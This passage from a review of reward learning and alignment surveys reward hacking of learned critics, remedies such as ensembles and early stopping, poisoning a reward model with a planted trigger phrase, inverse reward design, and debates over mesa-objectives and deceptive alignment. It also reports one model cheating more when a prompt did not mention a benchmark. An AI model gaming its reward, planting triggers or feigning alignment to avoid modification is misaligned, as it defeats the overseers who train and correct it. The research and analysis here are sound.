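**Refreshing the critic.** Training the critic on new judgements of the learner's latest outputs corrects errors that appear as those outputs change. If developers do this in k equal stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. At the distance where a single proxy reaches its peak, four stages would raise the total gain to 2.4 times that peak. This estimate assumes that every new critic is equally good. Refreshing doesn't remove the selection effect in the 100-candidate example. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system for web tasks that trains its reward model on the learner's own recent behaviour.

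Lyu and colleagues' results suggest another reason to repeat the check. An audit of the starting model can predict the first exploit but may miss the one that replaces it. In three of the six runs with only two planted patterns, the second pattern began to take hold between 10 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

**Ensembles.** Averaging several critics cancels errors that they don't share. In the 100-candidate example, averaging four critics with independent errors raises the winner's true quality from 1.8 to 2.2. If half of each critic's error variance is common to all four, it rises only to 2.0, and adding more such critics can't raise it above 2.05. This limitation is serious when the critics learn from the same data. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier studies found ensembles helpful, but *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that ensembles require training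 and running extra reward models. Its alternative leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so the learner can't keep optimising against the same list.

A KL penalty keeps the learner's outputs close to those the critic was trained on. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest, on theoretical grounds, increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

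**Early stopping.** Developers need a way to tell when true quality has peaked, because the training score usually keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes having the learner answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring how much less likely those answers are without it. The gap shrinks as the learner absorbs the rubric's requirements. In each of four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. In the medical run with the weak judge, training past the HealthBench peak lost a quarter of the gain. The method can't detect qualities that the rubric leaves out.

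Best-of-n sampling also needs a limit on the number of candidates considered. *Whether or Where?* (2026) sets this limit by comparing score ranks with true quality on an audit set.

A program can withhold the reward from outputs that fail a definite test, as Oved and colleagues' rule did for incomplete schedules. This works well against the faults that the test covers. But when Lyu and colleagues used such a test to block one pattern in each of four runs, the learner went on to exploit another pattern every time. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

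Some methods try to improve the critic before the learner can exploit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) suggests concentrating on the best outputs. In its theoretical comparison, a critic that misjudged the best outputs led to a collapse under strong optimisation, while ranking high-quality outputs accurately was enough to guide training. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that scoring a bad output as average can also slow learning, because the policy may get stuck near it.

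### Failures of learned signals and of all objectives

Learned signals are particularly prone to errors on unfamiliar outputs, because a learned critic has to generalise from examples, whereas a hand-written formula applies the same rule everywhere, even if the rule is wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned critic may give extremely high scores to some kinds of output that its examples don't cover. New labels can correct such errors.

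Bias in the judgements is harder to correct, because more data from the same people repeats it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as optimisation pressure building up on the bias. In an early robotics experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, people rewarded a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball, which a second camera could have revealed.

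An attacker can also plant errors in a learned signal. For example, someone who controls 1% of the comparisons could always mark answers containing a certain phrase as better. A reward model could learn to favour the phrase while remaining accurate on ordinary answers, so a standard accuracy test would miss the fault. The fault would affect training only if the model being trained produced the phrase often enough to be rewarded for it. Someone could also tamper with a fixed checker's code, but a reviewer could find the change by reading it.

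Missing requirements affect both kinds of signal. The transaction scorer didn't require a complete schedule, and the medical rubrics didn't penalise every loss of accuracy or clarity. More preference data or a more accurate judge doesn't fix an omission in the rubric. Access to the scoring process is a separate risk, and developers have to block it whether the score comes from a reward model, a person or a few lines of code.

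## Whether learning the loss settles what the system should want

Even if developers had a critic that no learner could exploit, they would still have had to decide what it should reward. They also couldn't be sure that a system trained with it was pursuing the goal they chose, because a different goal might have earned the same scores in training.

### Where the goal comes from

Learning the loss changes where people specify the goal, but they still have to specify it, whether through a hand-written task loss, the points in a game or their own judgements.

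The earlier toy example shows what happens without such an anchor. There the learned loss is φ(1 − θ)², one inner step takes θ from 0 to 0.2φ, and the task loss leads the outer loop to raise φ from its starting value of 1. Now suppose there is no task loss and the outer loop simply makes the learned loss itself as small as it can. After the inner step, the learned loss is

φ(1 − 0.2φ)²

and its slope at φ = 1 is +0.32, so the outer loop lowers φ. If φ can't be negative, it ends at zero, where every output has the same loss and the learner never moves. If φ can be negative, it keeps falling, and the loss pushes the learner away from 1.

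*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes the same failure for rewards, where a system free to set its own reward could give every output the maximum. Gershman notes that methods for learning a loss typically prevent this by tying the outer loop to an objective measure of task performance.

The choice of training tasks also specifies part of the goal. An outer loop that averages over ten tasks will accept a change that gains one point on each of nine tasks and loses eight on the tenth. If the tenth task is to recognise a rare disease, whoever chose the tasks has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much that disease matters.

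Using human judgements instead of a task loss doesn't settle what the system should want either. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. A reward inferred from a model of people's choices is still a proxy, and its quality depends on whose choices it was inferred from and how well the model describes them.

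### Agents that generate their own objectives

Gershman also asks whether an agent could choose its own goals, as people seem to do. The paper describes a study in which researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. When they told children to fetch the stickers, all of them walked straight to the box. When they invited the children to play, most followed the spiral.

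In the proposed design, the agent picks a goal, such as reaching a particular state, and gets a reward of 1 when it arrives. A "subjective function" determines which goal it picks. Choosing the goal with the highest expected return would not work, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest easy one. Gershman suggests choosing the goal with the highest expected prediction error, meaning the discounted sum of the differences between what the agent gets and what it predicted. In that sum, the predictions for intermediate states cancel, which leaves

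U = V − V̂

where V is the return the agent would really get and V̂ is its current estimate. For a goal it has mastered, both might be 0.9, so U is zero. For an impossible goal, both are zero, and so is U. For a goal it could reach more often than it predicts, V might be 0.6 and V̂ 0.2, so U is 0.4 and the agent chooses this goal. As its estimate improves, U shrinks and the agent moves on.

Under this rule, the agent also gets no lasting benefit from deceiving itself. If it declared every state rewarding, its estimates would soon rise to match, and U would fall back to zero. It could keep U high by learning slowly, but Gershman argues that this would lower the return it earns, so the function should also give some weight to V.

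The proposal explains how an agent might acquire a wide range of skills, but it does not favor goals that people would endorse. A kitchen robot could find it equally surprising to learn to stack plates or to smash them in a pattern. People would still have to limit the available goals or choose a different subjective function. Gershman acknowledges that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that its ability to handle a very large set of goals is unclear.

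### A written reward as evidence about the goal

Another approach keeps the hand-written reward but doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot meets lava, her reward gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in.

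Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward is proportional to

e^(βG)

where G is the true value, to her, of the behaviour it produces there, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Suppose that she could have written one of two rewards. In her training yard, one sends the robot along dirt and the other across four squares of grass. With β = 1, if each square of grass is really worth −1 to her, she writes the first reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. If each is worth +1, that probability is only 2%. Her choice is therefore strong evidence that she dislikes grass. But neither route crosses lava, so her choice is no evidence at all about lava.

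The robot then has to plan without a known reward for lava. Suppose the reward for crossing one square of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and that avoiding the square takes three extra steps, each with a reward of −1. The average reward for crossing is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst-case reward. That is −10 for the lava and −3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

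In a simulated test of this method, the training map had only dirt and grass apart from the target, while 5% of the test map was lava. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but conflicting readings for lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It still largely avoided lava when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. When her reward used the output of a terrain classifier, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

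The ambiguity of inferred rewards is useful here because the robot can use it to decide where to be careful. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest that it ask the designer instead. Their method also needs a set of possible true rewards, which they limited to weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that limit and requires only a prior over the possible rewards and a feasible way to update it. If the prior excludes what Alice wants, though, inference cannot find it, so specifying the prior is part of specifying the goal.

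### Outer and inner alignment

Getting the loss right might not be enough, because the trained system may pursue a different objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer alignment, which means closing the gap between the loss and what the programmers intend, from inner alignment, which means closing the gap between the loss and the objective the trained system pursues.

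A trained system needn't have an objective in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. If training does produce an optimiser, they call its objective the mesa-objective. Training selects this objective because it led to good performance, and programmers don't write it themselves.

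Their example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door. An agent that aims for red things would earn the same reward as one that aims for doors. The two would behave differently only in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, where the first agent might competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

A better formula for the loss can't fix this. Any loss that scores only the agents' behaviour in the training mazes gives both agents the same score, whether a person wrote the loss or an outer loop learned it. Adding mazes with blue doors would give the agents different scores, but nobody can anticipate every coincidence in the training data.

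Hubinger and colleagues describe three ways a capable system could come to behave as the loss rewards across many tasks. Its own objective could come to match the loss, or could refer to whatever the system has learned about the loss. The system could also keep a different objective and satisfy the loss only to avoid being changed, which they call deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment requires the system to have an objective that extends beyond the current training update, to know something about the training process, and to expect the threat of modification to end. In 2019 they called this analysis speculative and did not know which outcome training would favour.

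### Does a loss have to represent the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, thinks this division misdirects researchers. Turner criticizes the plan of writing a loss that captures what people want, training a system on it, and getting the system to care only about that loss.

One objection concerns what such a system would care about. Suppose a grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Unlike an agent that cares about diamonds, an agent that cares about the estimate has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks can be fooled in this way and concludes that developers should aim for an agent that values diamonds directly.

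The other objection concerns what a loss does. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the parameters change by

α × reward × ∇ln π(a|s)

so the reward sets the size and direction of an update. It isn't a goal handed to the agent. If two reward functions agree on every action the agent takes in training, they produce exactly the same agent from the same random draws, however much they disagree about everything else. Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants that behaviour for its own sake.

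Turner separates four things people mean by "loss": the computation a machine carries out, the mathematical function, a function that "represents" a goal, and something an agent wants to minimise. Turner would keep the first two meanings, replace talk of representing a goal with a description of the thinking the loss should produce, and ask for more specifics when people say that an agent wants low loss.

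People are the main evidence for this view. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't maximising the output of his brain's reward circuits, and Turner argues that values such as loyalty arose because people did not adopt reward as their goal. Turner estimates this is about one bit of evidence against the outer and inner division, which would halve the odds in its favour. That seems a reasonable weight for a single example from biology.

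The division's defenders have several replies. Hubinger has conceded, in a passage Turner quotes, that the terms rest on a false assumption that the way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimises it. But Hubinger also expects developers to need rewards that rule out other things an agent might learn. If a person rewards an agent for touching gold coins, the agent might learn to value silver coins as well, or learn to deceive the person watching. One reader accepts the chisel comparison but thinks it implies that alignment is harder, because developers would have even less control over what a system comes to value.

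Defenders can also point out that the loss is often a good guide to behaviour. Training tends to correct behaviour that produces a high loss, and a system with a low loss in many varied situations will probably have a low loss in similar ones. The chisel view is more useful only if it predicts behaviour better than this rule. Turner accepts the rule for chess, where a program can recognise a win and developers can reward winning.

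### Why the choice of reward may still matter

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, also holds that a reward function need not contain the finished goal. The brain's reward function consists largely of innate circuitry in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes argues that circuits fixed by the genome can't straightforwardly refer to concepts a person learns later, such as their children having fulfilling lives. People still come to care about such things, and the innate rewards strongly influence which ones.

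Byrnes draws a different lesson from this than Turner. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that researchers work mostly on how rewards change a model and very little on what the reward should be. *Reward Function Design* asks which rewards, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power, and takes human social instincts as evidence that some exist.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* sets out one theory of these instincts, that the reward circuits have partial access to a person's thoughts. Imagining a friend's disapproval of a lie is then unpleasant even if the friend will never find out about it. A reward that depends only on outward behaviour can punish only the lies that someone notices.

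*What Values May an AI Learn?* also explains why training on human approval might not produce honesty. Suppose users are right about 90% of the claims they ask about and approve of any answer that matches their beliefs. An honest system earns approval 90% of the time, while a system that tells users what they already believe always earns it. A critic trained to predict approval will therefore do better if it tracks users' beliefs instead of the truth, and the essay argues that tracking beliefs is no harder to learn. This argument concerns a critic trained from scratch. Current language models begin by learning from human writing, which the essay says probably helps explain why they are mostly nice.

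### Models that understand human values

Language models can now make moral judgements in ordinary words, which has reopened the question of how hard it is to specify a goal. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) distinguishes three things: understanding human values, providing a function that anyone can query about how good an outcome is, and caring about that function's outputs. A system could understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't provide the function.

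Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing a specification of human values, with judgements approaching those of an average person. This would surprise anyone who had expected specification to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, gave the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron. Soares called this "pretty realistic". Barnett doesn't expect language models to fail so dramatically on such tasks, and thinks MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is somewhat easier than they believed.

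In Barnett's summary, MIRI's researchers reply that they never doubted an AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them. Barnett accepts that this part remains unsolved but cites earlier writing in which MIRI also treated specification as a serious problem. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early.

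A further reply is that contact with the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. An AI with mistaken beliefs about physics will make poor predictions, while one that is indifferent to human welfare can still predict eclipses accurately. Optimists answer that training can correct values too, because developers can include as many moral examples as they like and penalise bad answers. That is true for situations that developers can present and judge, but it gives less assurance about situations that differ greatly from those in training, or in which a mistake would be irreversible.

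Developers already use language models roughly as Barnett imagined, as rubric judges that supply a reward. This strengthens the case that specifying a goal in words has become much easier. But a judge that agrees with an average person about ordinary outcomes can still become unreliable when a learner searches for high scores, a failure known as over-optimisation.

### Reading an objective back out in words

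If people can't fully specify a goal in advance, they may be able to check what a learned reward has taught a model. Obj-Disco, the method of Chen and colleagues described earlier, adds each objective to its list in four steps:

1. It finds prompts on which the current list predicts the reward badly.
2. A language model reads the responses to these prompts from successive versions of the trained model and proposes descriptions of what changed.
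3. The method selects the description that most reduces the remaining error.
4. It keeps this description only if several language-model judges score responses on it consistently and those scores follow a regular trend during training.

In one test, the reward model was supposed to make a chatbot more helpful. Obj-Disco's list of objectives gave a weight of 0.35 to specific and clear advice, 0.27 to longer responses, and 0.08 to being more permissive about illegal or unethical acts. Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective like this in 58.8% of 34 trials. Asking a language model to suggest objectives in a single pass never found one. A fixed list of 15 objectives prepared by people found one in 44.1% of trials, and with so few trials, the difference between this and Obj-Disco's result could be due to chance. The advantage of Obj-Disco is that nobody has to think of the objectives beforehand.

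The intermediate versions of the model seem to matter. When Chen and colleagues gave the method only the first and last versions, it found the undesirable behaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four when it had every version.

To measure how complete a list is, they train a new model on it, score that model with the original reward, and divide by the score of a model trained directly on the original reward. This ratio exceeded 90%, but it may overstate how complete the list is. Suppose a model scores 8 before training and 10 after training on the original reward. A list that captures only half of that improvement would produce a model that scores 9, for a ratio of 90%. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores changes this ratio without changing how it ranks outputs, so comparisons between methods are more informative than the percentage.

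People's judgements gave more modest results. Participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the single-pass method and 20.6% for the untrained model. In another study, participants saw example responses chosen by Obj-Disco and picked the objective behind them from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The descriptions seem to capture some of what the model learned, but a developer who relied on the examples alone would usually misidentify the objective. The method is also expensive to run, and its language-model judges may be biased.

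Obj-Disco describes the reward and the behaviour it produced, so it mainly helps with outer alignment. It can't show which objective, if any, a model pursues internally. For example, "goes to doors" and "goes to red things" would describe the maze agent's behaviour during training equally well.

### Findings that would change these views

A useful experiment would keep the reward the same and vary everything else about training. If the resulting systems behaved alike in unfamiliar situations, the loss would largely determine what they valued, and researchers would have good reason to concentrate on getting it right. Large differences would support Turner's chisel view. The work on inoculation prompting in *Shallow Beliefs* already gives that view some support. When the training prompt permitted an exploit, the exploit did less damage to other behaviour, even though it still earned the reward.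 Turner wrote in 2022 that if no new predictions from the chisel view were verified within about a year, that would be a reason to be more pessimistic about it.

The crucial evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' argument would come from inspecting trained systems. The argument would be stronger if researchers found a model that searched through plans using an objective different from its loss, and weaker if capable models worked without any such search. Byrnes's programme requires a reward function that makes agents considerate even when nobody could catch them misbehaving, preferably in agents of several designs.

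Barnett's view would gain support if, after a model had been trained against a judge for a long time, people still agreed with the judge about the outputs it scored highest. The rubric experiments gave mixed evidence on this, even with the stronger judge. MIRI's researchers would presumably want to see that models act on their moral judgements when the models don't appear to be under test. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of this in one of peralice's preliminary tests, cheating more often when the prompt didn't mention a benchmark.
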